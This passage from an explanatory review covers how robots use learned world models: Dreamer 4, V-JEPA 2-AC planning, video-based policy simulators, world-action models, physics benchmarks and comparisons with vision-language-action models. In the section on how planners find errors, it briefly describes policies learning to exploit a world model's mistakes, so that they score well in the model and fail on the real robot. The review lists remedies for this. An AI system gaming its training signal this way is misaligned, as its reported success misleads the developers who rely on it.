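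The main bottleneck was vision rather than language. Policies did much worse when the vision encoder was kept fixed during robot training, while keeping the language part fixed mattered less. Training the encoder on robot actions beforehand improved the results, even when it then stayed fixed. To grasp a cup by its handle, a robot has to position its gripper at the right angle, but a caption can be correct without specifying the handle's exact angle, so an encoder trained on captions may never learn to represent it.

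Most of these models were small, with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and the tests used only one camera image and no information about the robot's joints. Much larger models might behave differently, and Fable 5.2's jump on RoboDojo is some evidence that they do. But for models of the size developers currently put inside a VLA, progress on standard language and image tests is a poor predictor of how well the robot will move.

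## How do robots use learned world models?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images directly to movements, without having to predict their effects. A world model predicts those effects, and robot developers use it in four main ways.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Where it tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in imagination | Recordings with actions and rewards | A trained policy | The policy learns tricks that work only in the model |
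| Planning | A camera image, a goal and candidate actions | The next action | It is slow, and predictions get worse further ahead |
| Simulation | A starting image and a policy's actions | A video of the attempt, for training or scoring | Objects change, vanish or move in impossible ways |
| World-action model | Camera images and an instruction | Actions, often with a predicted video | It needs a lot of computation and reacts late |

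### Practice in imagination

Reinforcement learning takes a huge number of attempts, and a robot's early attempts break things. The Dreamer systems get around this by learning a world model and training the policy on attempts simulated in it.

Dreamer 3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. It still had to gather experience by playing the real game for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours, which would take a robot arm 58 days of nonstop operation.

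Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed the need to play. Their system, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and didn't touch the game until the test. Its training has three stages:

1. One network learns to compress each video frame into a latent state. A second network learns to predict the next latent state from the earlier ones and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
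2. The model also learns to predict what the human player did and whether a task succeeded. This provides a rough policy and a reward model.
3. The policy practises. Starting from a moment in a real recording, it picks an action, the world model predicts the next state, the reward model scores it, and the cycle repeats.

An imagined rollout is much shorter than a game, so the reward often lies beyond its end. Dreamer 4 therefore also learns to estimate the value of a state, which is the expected total of

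r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the coming rewards and γ, set to 0.997, makes later ones count less. At the end of a rollout, the value estimate stands in for everything that would have happened next. If an action leads to a higher total than the estimate, training makes that action more likely, and if the total is lower, less likely.

A reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) away counts for only about 5% as much as an immediate one (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Experienced players need about 24,000 actions to get a diamond, so at the start of the game a diamond would count for almost nothing. Dreamer 4 was instead trained on 20 shorter tasks. People worked out the order of the tasks, and in the test a fixed list of prompts led Dreamer 4 from one to the next.

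In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It found a diamond in only 0.7% of games, but no earlier system had found one by learning only from recordings. Practice in imagination helped most with the hardest items. A VLA that the same researchers built from Gemma 3 made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games, even though Gemma 3 is a general model and Dreamer 4's world model learned only from Minecraft.

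To test the world model itself, a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model, which tended to add large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's world model can only use the last 9.6 seconds of video, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. MIT's Vincent Sitzmann calls short memory the "goldfish problem" in Woods (2026), *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*. If a player turns away from a mountain, it may be gone when they turn back. A kitchen robot relying on such a model could likewise lose track of a cup behind a cupboard door.

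The most useful result for robotics may be that Dreamer 4 needed few action labels. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but included the players' actions for only 100 of those hours. The model still got between 85% and 100% of the improvement in predictions that a full set of labels brings, depending on the measure. If this held for robots, a model could learn most of the physics from ordinary video, and developers would need robot recordings only to connect it to the robot's commands. That is far from certain, because every Minecraft player has the same body and the same keys, whereas the people in internet videos have hands unlike any robot's.

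Hafner and colleagues also trained a world model on recordings of a real robot. People could steer a simulated arm inside the model to pick up objects and flip over a bowl, but the researchers didn't train a policy to control the physical arm. An earlier system, DayDreamer, did apply practice inside a world model to physical robots, as Wang and colleagues note.

### Planning

A planner uses the world model while the robot is working. Early versions predicted the camera's future pixels for each candidate action. PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer, switched to latent states so that the planner didn't have to generate an image for each action it considered. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) combined planning in a latent space with pretraining on more than a million hours of internet video. It uses joint-embedding prediction, an approach recommended by Yann LeCun, one of its co-authors.

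During pretraining, the software removes patches from a video and the model has to predict what they contained. It predicts an encoder's description of the missing patches rather than their pixels. The loss is

L = ‖P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)‖₁,

where x is the video with patches missing, y is the complete video and Δ marks where the gaps are. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and the bars with the small 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes slowly, as a running average of E. Using the copy to produce the targets helps stop the encoder from collapsing to the same output for every video.

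V-JEPA 2 initially learns nothing about actions. To create V-JEPA 2-AC, the researchers froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from DROID, an open robot dataset. The predictor also receives the gripper's position and each movement it makes. Nobody had to label the tasks or remove failed attempts. V-JEPA 2-AC is a world model in the strict sense because its predictions depend on the robot's actions.

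To make the robot do something, a person supplies a photo of the desired result. The planner then works as follows:

1. Encode the current camera image and the goal photo.
2. Sample several hundred candidate action sequences at random.
3. Use the world model to predict the latent state that each sequence leads to.
4. Score each sequence by how close its predicted state is to the goal's.
5. Keep the best few, and sample new candidates from a distribution with their average and spread.
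6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times.
7. Carry out the first action of the best plan, take a new picture and start again.

Suppose the gripper should move 8 cm to the right. The first candidates might range from 13 cm left to 13 cm right, and the best of them from 5 to 11 cm right. The next batch will cluster around 8 cm, and a few more rounds will narrow the range further. This search is called the cross-entropy method. Replanning after every action is called model-predictive control. It closes the loop, so a bad prediction causes one poor movement rather than ruining the whole task.

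Assran and colleagues tested the planner in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, an older VLA they fine-tuned on all of DROID. Each figure below covers 20 attempts.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
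| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The robot succeeded more often at the full task of placing a cup than at grasping alone, which is odd because it can't place a cup without grasping it. There were few attempts, and the two tasks used different goal photos, so differences of 15 points may not mean much. The gap between 80% and 15% is too large for these factors to explain.

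Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC is slow. In the speed test, the planner considered 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds, which took 16 seconds per action on one graphics card. The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which they had adapted to accept robot actions. Cosmos took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many candidates, or about 150 times as long per prediction, and the robot never managed to pick up and place an object with it. Picking and placing takes 18 actions, so the robot would need about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos.

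In that test the planner also looked only one action ahead. This works for reaching, where every good movement brings the gripper closer to its target, but not for fetching a cup, because the gripper may first have to move away from the destination. The researchers therefore gave the robot two extra photos, one of the cup in the gripper and one of the cup near its destination. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the image alone which way "left" is for the arm.

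### How errors grow

Predicting further ahead would remove the need for extra photos, but it makes the predictions less accurate, because after the first step the model's input is its own previous prediction, including any mistakes.

Suppose each prediction adds an error of 1 mm, and each step multiplies the error that is already there by L. After n steps, the total in millimetres is

1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹ = (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

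If L is 1, the errors add up, and after 50 steps the prediction is off by 5 cm. If L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 1 cm, but if L is 1.1, it is more than a metre after 50 steps. The value of L depends on the physics. A cup sliding into a slot in the dishwasher rack ends up in the same place even if it starts a little to one side, so L is below 1. L is above 1 for a cup balanced on the edge of the counter, because a tiny difference decides whether it falls.

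In practice, errors usually grow faster than in this calculation. As the predicted states drift, they look less like the training data, so each step adds a larger error. This is one reason that, as Yu and colleagues point out, many world models look good when they predict from real recordings but deteriorate sharply when a policy has to act on the model's own output.

Developers limit drift in several ways. Some keep rollouts short. Dreamer 4 starts each rollout from a real recording and slightly corrupts the past frames it feeds back into the model, so that the model learns to tolerate imperfect input. V-JEPA 2-AC trains on both one-step and two-step predictions, so part of its training involves continuing from its own output.

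### How planners find the errors

Drift would happen even if the robot chose its actions at random. Searching for the best action also tends to select actions whose results the model overestimates, as with the sliding cup.

The effect can be large even when the model is unbiased. Suppose 10 candidate movements would all leave the cup equally far from its goal, and the model's error for each is random, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The candidate that looks best will on average look about 1.5 cm better than it is. With 800 candidates, the gap grows to about 3.2 cm, so a more thorough search makes the result fall further short of the prediction. Real candidates differ, and searching longer also finds better ones, but beyond some point the planner mostly finds movements that look better only because of the model's errors.

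A policy trained inside a world model can gradually learn to exploit the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that a cup sticks to the outside of the gripper, reinforcement learning will reward the policy for touching cups instead of grasping them, so its success rate will rise in the model but fall on the real robot.

One remedy is to train several world models and distrust any action for which their predictions differ. Their predictions are likely to match in situations that appear often in the data and to be wrong in different ways elsewhere. Another is to keep the robot close to familiar behaviour. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner can't consider movements of more than about 13 cm, because the training data contains few larger ones. Dreamer 4 penalizes its policy during practice for departing from the one it learned by imitating people. Both remedies keep the robot close to what people did,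 so it will rarely discover a better way.

Dreamer 4 has two further safeguards against optimistic predictions. Its world model isn't given the policy's task as an input. If it were, it might learn that recordings labelled "get a diamond" tend to contain diamonds, and predict one whatever the policy did. The researchers also trained the world model on ordinary stretches of play, without the extra successful examples they gave the policy.

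It is hard to know how well such measures work, because few developers check. Yu and colleagues want papers to report an "exploitability gap" that shows how much a planner or policy benefits from the model's mistakes. They found that recent work on video-based world models rarely reports anything similar.

### Simulation

Engineers have long tested robot policies in physics simulators, but someone has to build a virtual copy of every object, and it is hard to simulate cloth, liquids and people. A video model could in principle produce any scene from a photo or a sentence.

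Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is the best-known interactive video generator. According to Woods, Sitzmann thinks robotics is the "real reason" Google and others put so much money into such models. Hafner and colleagues had to leave Genie 3 out of their 2025 comparison of world models because it accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button, whereas a two-armed robot may need 14 precise numbers per step. They also judged that interactive video generators still struggled with the exact physics of how objects interact.

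Nvidia's Cosmos is a family of video models that developers can download and adapt. The version that Assran and colleagues used was trained on 20 million hours of video and needed further training on DROID to add robot actions. Cosmos is therefore more of a starting point for building a simulated world, while Genie 3 is closer to a finished one.

Developers can use a video simulator to make training data. The simulator generates videos of a robot doing a task, other software infers the actions that would produce each video, and a policy learns from the videos and actions as if a person had demonstrated the task. This is cheap, but if a video shows a cup passing through a rack, the policy learns a movement that would break a real cup.

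The other use is to test policies. A company that trains a new version of its policy every week can't run each one through hundreds of real trials, and some tests would be dangerous. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) tried to replace some of these trials with video. The team further trained Veo 2, Google's video generator, on robot recordings until it could turn a starting image and a series of robot poses into a video of the result. The model generates the views from all four of the robot's cameras at once because the policy needs them all.

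The policy sees the generated images, outputs an action chunk and receives new images that show its effect. After eight seconds, a person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded. The team tested eight versions of a VLA this way on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and then ran the same tests on a real two-armed robot. The study included more than 1,600 real trials.

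The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but it predicted success rates that were too low. Its results are good enough for choosing which version to try on the robot first, but not for deciding whether any of them is safe to sell.

The team also tested unfamiliar conditions by using an image editor to alter a photo of the scene, from which the simulator then continued. The edit added a soft toy lying nearby, a coloured cloth as a new background, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the soft toys would affect performance least and the unfamiliar object most. It also showed why the policy failed. When told to pick up a pink brush, the robot went for a more familiar banana.

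The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these conditions was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. There were only four kinds of change, and if the correlation was calculated from only four points, unrelated numbers would produce one at least this high about 7% of the time. The simulator's ranking errors were small. For each condition, the team found the largest difference in real success rate between it and another condition that the simulator had ranked in the wrong order. These differences averaged 6 percentage points.

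In another test, the team generated scenes with hazards, such as a knife or a person's hand near the object the robot had to pick up. Some policies behaved dangerously in the videos, and the team reproduced examples on the real robot. This seems like the most valuable use of such a simulator, because it can reveal dangerous behavior without putting anyone at risk. But safe behavior in simulation proves little, since the simulator may have the physics wrong.

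Loading a dishwasher takes minutes, so simulating it would leave much more time for errors to build up and objects to vanish than the eight-second limit allows. The policies also hadn't trained inside the simulator, so they couldn't have learned its weaknesses. If developers trained policies against the simulator's scores, they would need new real-world trials to check whether the ranking still held.

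### World-action models

A video generator can show a cup going into a dishwasher, but as Sitzmann says, "pixels don't control a robot". His group has tried generating a video of a human hand picking up a mug, then tracking the hand and making a robot follow its path. World-action models build the conversion from video to movement into the policy. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes three ways to do this.

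The oldest approach is to predict a video of the task first, then work out the robot's actions from it. UniPi, from 2023, generated the video from an instruction and the current image. A second network, called an inverse dynamics model, then inferred the actions from pairs of consecutive frames. LingBot-VA, from 2026, uses the same approach but starts with Wan, an open video generator, and trains it further on 16,000 hours of robot data. It also takes in new camera images as the robot moves, instead of relying on one long video generated at the start.

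DreamZero, which is built on a 14-billion-parameter version of the video generator Wan, generates video and actions together. Video generators like Wan turn noise into frames in much the same way as π0.7's action expert turns noise into movements, so developers can add actions to the same process. The network receives a noisy mixture of future video and future actions and learns to remove the noise from both. Cosmos Policy also encodes the actions as extra video frames, so that the network's output keeps the format it had in pretraining.

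Fast-WAM learns to predict video during training but doesn't generate video when the robot is running. Instead, it produces actions directly from the video model's internal representation of the scene.

Supporters expect these models to learn new movements from less robot data than a VLA needs. A VLA's vision-language model has learned to describe pictures, so it has to learn nearly everything about movement from robot recordings. A video model has already learned from many clips of hands reaching, doors opening and objects falling, often with captions that connect the motion to words. A predicted video should also help the policy the way subgoal images helped π0.7. Continuing to predict video during robot training may also keep the policy from memorizing a small set of demonstrations.

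NVIDIA presents these as hypotheses rather than findings. It makes Cosmos and sells the chips that large video models run on, so it would profit if the hypotheses were right. One weakness is that video shows movement but not force. A clip of someone picking up an egg looks almost the same whether they squeeze gently or nearly break it.

An example from NVIDIA shows that a video generator can learn a lot, but that a robot can use little of it directly. NVIDIA gave Google's Veo 3.1 a photo of a robot arm next to a toaster and asked for a video of the arm pushing down the lever and then picking up an orange. The video was smooth, and the arm did things in the right order. But it didn't push the lever all the way down and at times seemed to pull it up, and its two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand, which no motor command can make a real gripper do.

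Like π0.7's subgoal generator, a world-action model that generates video from an instruction doesn't predict the effect of a particular action, so the robot can't use it to compare actions. The company Sereact tries to address this with a system that generates several possible futures, scores them for progress, risk and efficiency, and acts on the best. This reintroduces planning, with its delays and its tendency to pick unrealistically good futures.

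Training costs are hard to compare. NVIDIA uses the rule of thumb

C ≈ 6NT,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters being trained and T the number of tokens processed. DreamZero's robot training adjusted 14 billion parameters over about 107 billion tokens, which comes to 9 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 8,400 hours on one H100 chip. MolmoAct2, a recent VLA, needed about as much for its own robot training.

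The larger difference is in pretraining, because a video contains about ten times as many tokens as the few images a VLA receives. NVIDIA estimates that training a model like DreamZero from scratch takes about 51 × 10²¹ operations, compared with 6.9 × 10²¹ for one small VLA. This comparison overstates how much computation video adds, since the VLA has fewer than 2 billion parameters. A lab that downloads Wan also avoids the computation used to pretrain it.

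Delay is harder to avoid. World-action models that generate video while the robot is running take 590 to 800 milliseconds per action chunk, compared with about 190 for π0.5. A cup that slips from the gripper falls 18 cm in 190 milliseconds. In 590 milliseconds it would fall 1.7 metres, which is more than the height of a kitchen counter.

Fast-WAM is several times faster because it generates no video while the robot acts, and in simulated tests it nearly matches LingBot-VA without the 16,000 hours of robot data. If that also holds on physical robots, most of the benefit of video prediction comes from what the network learns in training, and predicting video while the robot acts adds little. NVIDIA isn't convinced yet, because the evidence comes from simulation and very few models.

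## Do world models get physics right, and do they make robots better?

Getting physics right and being useful to a robot need separate tests. A video model can generate a realistic-looking cup that stops in the wrong place, while a latent model can help a robot place the cup correctly without producing any images. As of late 2026, the best video generators still make frequent physical mistakes. Adding a world model to a robot policy often raises its success rate, but there is no convincing evidence yet that world-action models control robots better than vision-language-action models (VLAs) when both have the same data and computation.

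### Physics in generated video

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues studied how video models learn mechanics. They trained models on simulated videos of balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or flew through the air. Because the simulator follows known laws, they could measure how wrong each generated video was.

The models were almost perfect when the balls' speeds and sizes fell within the range of the training videos. They made fewer mistakes on new combinations of familiar objects if their training had covered more combinations. But they failed with speeds and sizes outside the training range, and neither more data nor larger models helped. The models seemed to imitate the most similar training video instead of applying a general rule, much as Vafa and colleagues' model predicted orbits without learning Newton's law.

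The models were small and trained only on simple shapes, so the study is weak evidence about today's generators. The failure may also matter less for robots than it seems, because a robot that moves ordinary cups at ordinary speeds mostly stays within the range of its training data and could work without a general law of motion.

Physics-IQ, a benchmark from 2025, uses recordings of real events. A model has to continue a scene, and software compares its video with what really happened. One part of the score marks the area A where things move in the generated video and the area B where they move in the real one, then computes

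IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B),

which is the overlap divided by the total area covered. If the real cup slides 17 cm and the generated cup stops after 11 cm on the same line, the result is about 11/17, or 65%, however good the cup looks. Other parts of the score check the timing of the movement and the difference between pixels. Since two real recordings of the same event never match exactly, the final score also allows for natural variation.

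The first models tested, including Sora and Runway, did badly. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) recounts that the realism of their videos was only weakly related to their physical accuracy. This makes sense because viewers can't see friction, so a cup that slides 11 cm before stopping looks as believable as one that slides 17 cm.

A picture doesn't show friction, so some of a model's errors come from missing information rather than bad physics. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports that, on a corrected version of Physics-IQ, one of its models scored 36.0 out of 100 when it started from a single image, 43.6 with a more detailed description, and 45.1 when given video of the beginning of the event. The model was better at predicting where things would move than when. All of the models in that comparison had extra training meant to improve their physics, and they scored between 29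 and 44 from a single image.

Recent commercial generators are much better than the ones in the original study, according to *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), but they still do poorly on newer tests. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (7 October 2026) covers 40 tasks in mechanics, optics, fluids, heat, electromagnetism and surface tension. Its software measures quantities in the generated video and checks them against physical criteria, so it doesn't need a real recording to compare against. The best of eight models scored 57.76 out of 100.

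With this kind of measurement, a tester can catch a wrong video of the sliding cup without knowing the friction. If the cup starts at 1.0 m/s and the friction coefficient is 0.3, it should travel 8.5 cm in the first tenth of a second, 5.6 cm in the next and 2.6 cm in the one after that. Each distance is about 3 cm shorter than the last. On a more slippery table, the difference would be smaller but still constant until the cup stopped.

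*PVBench* (2026) scores the same videos on both appearance and physics. The best model overall, Seedance 2.5, scored between 67.7 and 96.8 for following the description and for visual quality, but only between 29.0 and 55.6 on the four physical measures. Mechanics and conservation laws were particular weaknesses. Some models that made better-looking videos ranked lower on physics.

People aren't ideal judges of the physics in generated videos, because they have to distinguish correct physics from physics that only looks correct. *PhyGround* (2026) therefore gave its raters separate criteria for each physical law when they judged videos from eight models.

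These results are on scales too different to combine into a measure of progress. They also don't measure how well the models predict the effects of different actions, which is what a robot needs most. This is because the models usually receive images and a description such as "a hand pushes the cup", rather than a particular movement of a particular arm.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness

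A more accurate world model doesn't always lead to better decisions, a problem known in model-based reinforcement learning as objective mismatch. Yu and colleagues point out that a model accurate everywhere would be good enough for planning, but no model of limited size is that accurate. A model that is accurate only where the task requires it can work very well.

Suppose again that a cup should stop after 17 cm, the edge of the table is 20 cm away, and the table is slippery. Two world models predict the results of three pushes.

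| | Real distance | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 9 cm | 9 cm | 3 cm |
| 0.8 m/s | 16 cm | 15 cm | 16 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 25 cm (falls) | 18 cm | 40 cm |
| Average error | | 2.7 cm | 7 cm |
| Planner's choice | | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |

Model A is more than twice as accurate on average, but a planner using it pushes the cup onto the floor. A planner using Model B puts the cup 1 cm from the target, even though the model is badly wrong about two of the three pushes. Value-aware model learning tries to prevent failures like Model A's by giving more weight in training to errors that change the estimated value of an action.

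Yu and colleagues argue that makers of video-based world models are repeating an old mistake by judging the models on image quality. The researchers sort the evidence into eight levels, which the examples on the right apply to the cup.

| Level | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Visual plausibility | The cup looks real |
| L1 | Match with a recorded future | The video matches a recording of someone's push |
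| L2 | Match with the instruction | The hand pushes the cup and doesn't lift it |
| L3 | Physical plausibility | The cup slows down and doesn't sink into the table |
| L4 | Effects of different actions | A harder push sends the cup the right distance further |
| L5 | Rewards and outcomes | The model correctly predicts whether the cup will fall |
| L6 | Ranking of policies | The policy that does best in the model also does best on the table |
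| L7 | Better decisions | The robot does better with the model than without it |

The levels are ordered by how directly each kind of evidence bears on decisions, and a model can have evidence at a higher level without having it at every lower one. V-JEPA 2, which plans without generating images, has evidence at L7 but none at L0. Google's Veo simulator has evidence at L6 because it ranked eight policies in nearly the right order. Yu and colleagues think L4 may be the minimum for a world model meant to guide a robot.

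Developers claim more than their evidence shows when they use results from low levels to support a claim about a higher one. For example, a developer might say that a world model can replace a physics simulator for comparing policies (L6) because its videos closely resemble real recordings (L1). Results in *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) show that this inference can fail. Cosmos-Predict 2.5 scored 0.93 for similarity to real video, and Ctrl-World scored 0.92. But when policies of varying quality ran inside the two models, only the success rates in Ctrl-World correlated strongly with those in a conventional simulator.

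Results at L7 can also mislead. If a robot improves after practising in a world model, the improvement might come from the reward model, the training method or data selection. Yu and colleagues reviewed about forty papers that use world models for decisions or training data. Many reported only image accuracy (L1) and final success rate (L7), leaving out the levels that would help explain the success. Only about a dozen tested whether the model ranked policies correctly.

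### Does better-looking video mean better control?

WorldArena is the most direct attempt to answer this. It compares 14 video and world models on 16 measures of video quality, then tests some of them on a simulated two-armed robot. In one test, a model generates videos of a task, other software adds the actions, and the VLA π0.5 trains on the result. In another, a model plans by generating a video, which software converts directly into the robot's movements. The table shows success rates on two tasks.

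| Model | Bottle: π0.5 trained on its videos | Bell: π0.5 trained on its videos | Bottle: planning | Bell: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 45% | 71% | 20% | 21% |
| RoboMaster | 7% | 68% | 8% | 20% |
| Vidar | 13% | 53% | 2% | 19% |
| Wan 2.2 | 15% | 41% | 12% | 20% |
| TesserAct | 1% | 35% | 1% | 35% |
| Genie Envisioner | 7% | 21% | 10% | 20% |

For comparison, π0.5 succeeded in 77% of attempts with the bottle and 66% with the bell after training on real data. The generated videos were nearly useless for some tasks and about as good as real data for others. With 100 attempts each, the difference between WoW's 71% on the bell and the 66% from real data could easily be luck.

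Shang and colleagues combined the 16 measures into one video score. The score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with usefulness as training data and 0.360 with planning performance. They conclude that good video doesn't translate into good control.

That conclusion is probably right, but these correlations are weak evidence for it. If the last correlation comes from the six models in the table, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9. WoW had the sharpest images of the six and was the most useful overall, but Vidar had the second sharpest and was the worst planner. The comparison also doesn't show how well the best-looking video works for control, because the six didn't include Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, the two models that people rated highest.

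In WorldArena, people gave Veo and Wan 2.6 the highest marks for physics, but the two models scored only about a quarter as high as Ctrl-World at reproducing the recorded path of the robot's arm. This comparison is unfair to them because Ctrl-World receives the robot's actions as input and had trained on the benchmark's data. Veo had to guess the path, and a different path might have worked just as well.

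*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that measures how much correct predictions help a robot. The experimenters gave the software that converts video into movements the true future images, as if a perfect world model had produced them. The robot succeeded at the bottle task in 66% of attempts, compared with 32% without future images and 33% with the images in the wrong order. So accurate predictions can double a robot's success rate. But about a third of attempts failed even with perfect predictions, so a better video model couldn't have prevented those failures.

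The researchers also trained policies by reinforcement learning inside seven world models, with three kinds of reward. Every combination improved on the starting policy. The best results were 75% for the bell, up from 44%, and 71% for the bottle, up from 55%. Training in the conventional simulator did better, at 87% and 79%. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because they ran each combination only once and reported the best result reached during training.

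Adding touch did not clarify the link between prediction and control. Wan 2.2 predicted touch signals best and plugged in an HDMI cable every time, but it never lifted a bottle. A simpler policy without a world model lifted the bottle in 80% of attempts.

On a physical robot, many of the results were close to zero. When used as planners, the models succeeded in 0% to 30% of attempts at pouring water and 0% to 50% of attempts at wiping a table. Jin and colleagues ran only 10 to 20 trials for each condition, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but success in simulation predicted success on the robot poorly.

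### What 160 benchmarks leave out

To find out whether predicting the future helps a robot, one would run a policy that uses a world model and a similar policy that doesn't, on the same tasks, and compare their success rates. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, looked for benchmarks that do this. They would calculate

advantage of prediction = success rate with a world model − success rate of a matched direct policy

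separately for each ability, since prediction should help most when objects are out of sight or a task has many steps. A single average could hide a large gain on hidden objects behind a loss on tasks that require quick reactions.

Jena and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks can't show whether world models make robots better. Of the 160 benchmarks they found, only 11 explicitly compare a world model with a direct policy, another 11 do so partially, and 138 don't. Only four of the 160 convert predictions into actions and score the results.

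One of the four is World-in-World, which runs world models in a closed loop and scores whether they complete tasks. Like WorldArena, it supports the view that visual quality is not the same as task success. It doesn't include a VLA, however, so it can show which world models are more useful but not whether a robot needs a world model.

Even the count of 11 looks too high. Jena and colleagues define an explicit comparison as one between a world-model policy and a VLA, but six of the seven examples in their detailed breakdown date from 2019 to 2022, before the first VLAs. Several of these test reasoning about videos, with no robot acting. A stricter count would probably be much lower, which strengthens their point about the gap.

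Their conclusion applies to benchmarks as published, though, not to every possible experiment. LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, accepts any kind of policy, so researchers can train a VLA and a world-action model on the same recordings and test both on it.

### World-action models against VLAs

A fair comparison is hard to design. *WorldFoundry* (2026) argues that the decisive evidence would be better task completion and recovery from mistakes when data, robots and delays are comparable. But the two kinds of policy start from different pretrained models, and NVIDIA estimates that a large video model can take several times more computation to pretrain than the model inside a small VLA.

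Whether to count that computation depends on the question. A company that can download either model for free mainly cares about how much robot data it has to collect and how fast the robot reacts. A test of whether video teaches a robot more than images and text should also use models with comparable pretraining.

Experiments that compare versions of the same policy avoid most of these problems. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares two versions of a policy built on Qwen3.5-2B, a vision-language model. They have the same design and training settings, but one also learns to predict features of the future during training. This raised success from 77.0% to 81.1% on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO that changes the lighting, camera position and objects, among other things. The robot doesn't need to predict anything when it acts, so the improvement adds no delay. This fits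 the results of Fast-WAM, which predicts video only in training.

*TAPESTRY* (2026), whose policy starts from a video generator, reports a much larger effect. The policy succeeded 78% of the time when it learned to produce video and actions together, and 36% when the two had separate training objectives but the same data, starting model and settings. Without any video prediction in training, it succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 13% for a model trained from scratch. The video objective was essential to this design, but training probably went wrong in the 0% case, since that policy did worse than one without pretraining. The 78-point difference therefore shouldn't be taken as the general value of prediction. The experiment also didn't include a VLA.

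How developers add the prediction matters too. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) compares an ordinary VLA with four versions that use different kinds of world modelling. No design was best on every task. At emptying a bin, the ordinary VLA succeeded in 19% of attempts, and the other four in 12%, 28%, 29% and 34%. At hanging a mug, all five succeeded in 5% to 7% of attempts.

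Another option is to leave the VLA unchanged and use a world model to choose among its suggestions. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a VLA proposed eight possible movements and a world model picked the one with the best predicted result. Average success on 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%, and the success rate didn't fall on any task. On new versions of familiar objects, average success rose from 25% to 49%.

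Two checks make this result more convincing. Replacing the trained world model with an untrained one made the robot worse than the VLA alone, so the benefit didn't come just from having more suggestions. On seven tasks with room for improvement, the world model achieved 82% of the gain that a perfect simulator would have given. The two setups didn't use equal computation, though, because the VLA alone doesn't generate and evaluate eight options. With entirely new objects or movements, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, which can't help if all eight suggestions are bad.

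Direct comparisons between the two kinds of policy have given mixed results. *OpenWAM* (2026) compared StarVLA, a VLA, with Fast-WAM, a world-action model, without additional pretraining on robot data for either. Fast-WAM did better under conditions that resembled its training, but StarVLA did much better on LIBERO-Plus. Supporters of world-action models would hope for the opposite, since they expect video pretraining to help robots cope with new situations. The result is more believable because it came from developers of a world-action model, who had an interest in the other outcome. Still, the two policies start from different pretrained models and may not have used equal computation. The paper suggests that more data could fix the weaknesses of both.

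Comparisons of published scores are less informative. *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists LIBERO-Plus results from other papers, with 85.7% for the VLA π0.5, 69.5% for the world-action model LingBot-VA and 53.6% for π0, an earlier VLA. The gap between the two VLAs is about twice the gap between π0.5 and LingBot-VA, so data and training methods must matter a great deal, and nobody matched them across these models.

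Model size can also distort the results. *EgoStudy* (2026) uses first-person video to train a VLA with a 4-billion-parameter backbone and a world-action model with a 14-billion-parameter one. With a 5-billion-parameter video backbone instead, the world-action model became worse at applying what it had learned from people to robots. A comparison at equal size might therefore favour VLAs, while one between the best available versions of each might favour world-action models.

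Success rates may also miss real differences. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that world-action models often moved the target object closer to its goal and disturbed other objects less. But it used publicly available models that had been trained differently, tested them only in simulation, and describes its evidence as associative. *Rho* (2026), a VLA from September, cites the shortage of controlled comparisons as one reason for building on a vision-language model instead of a video model.

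## Can robotics repeat the data and scaling recipe of language models?

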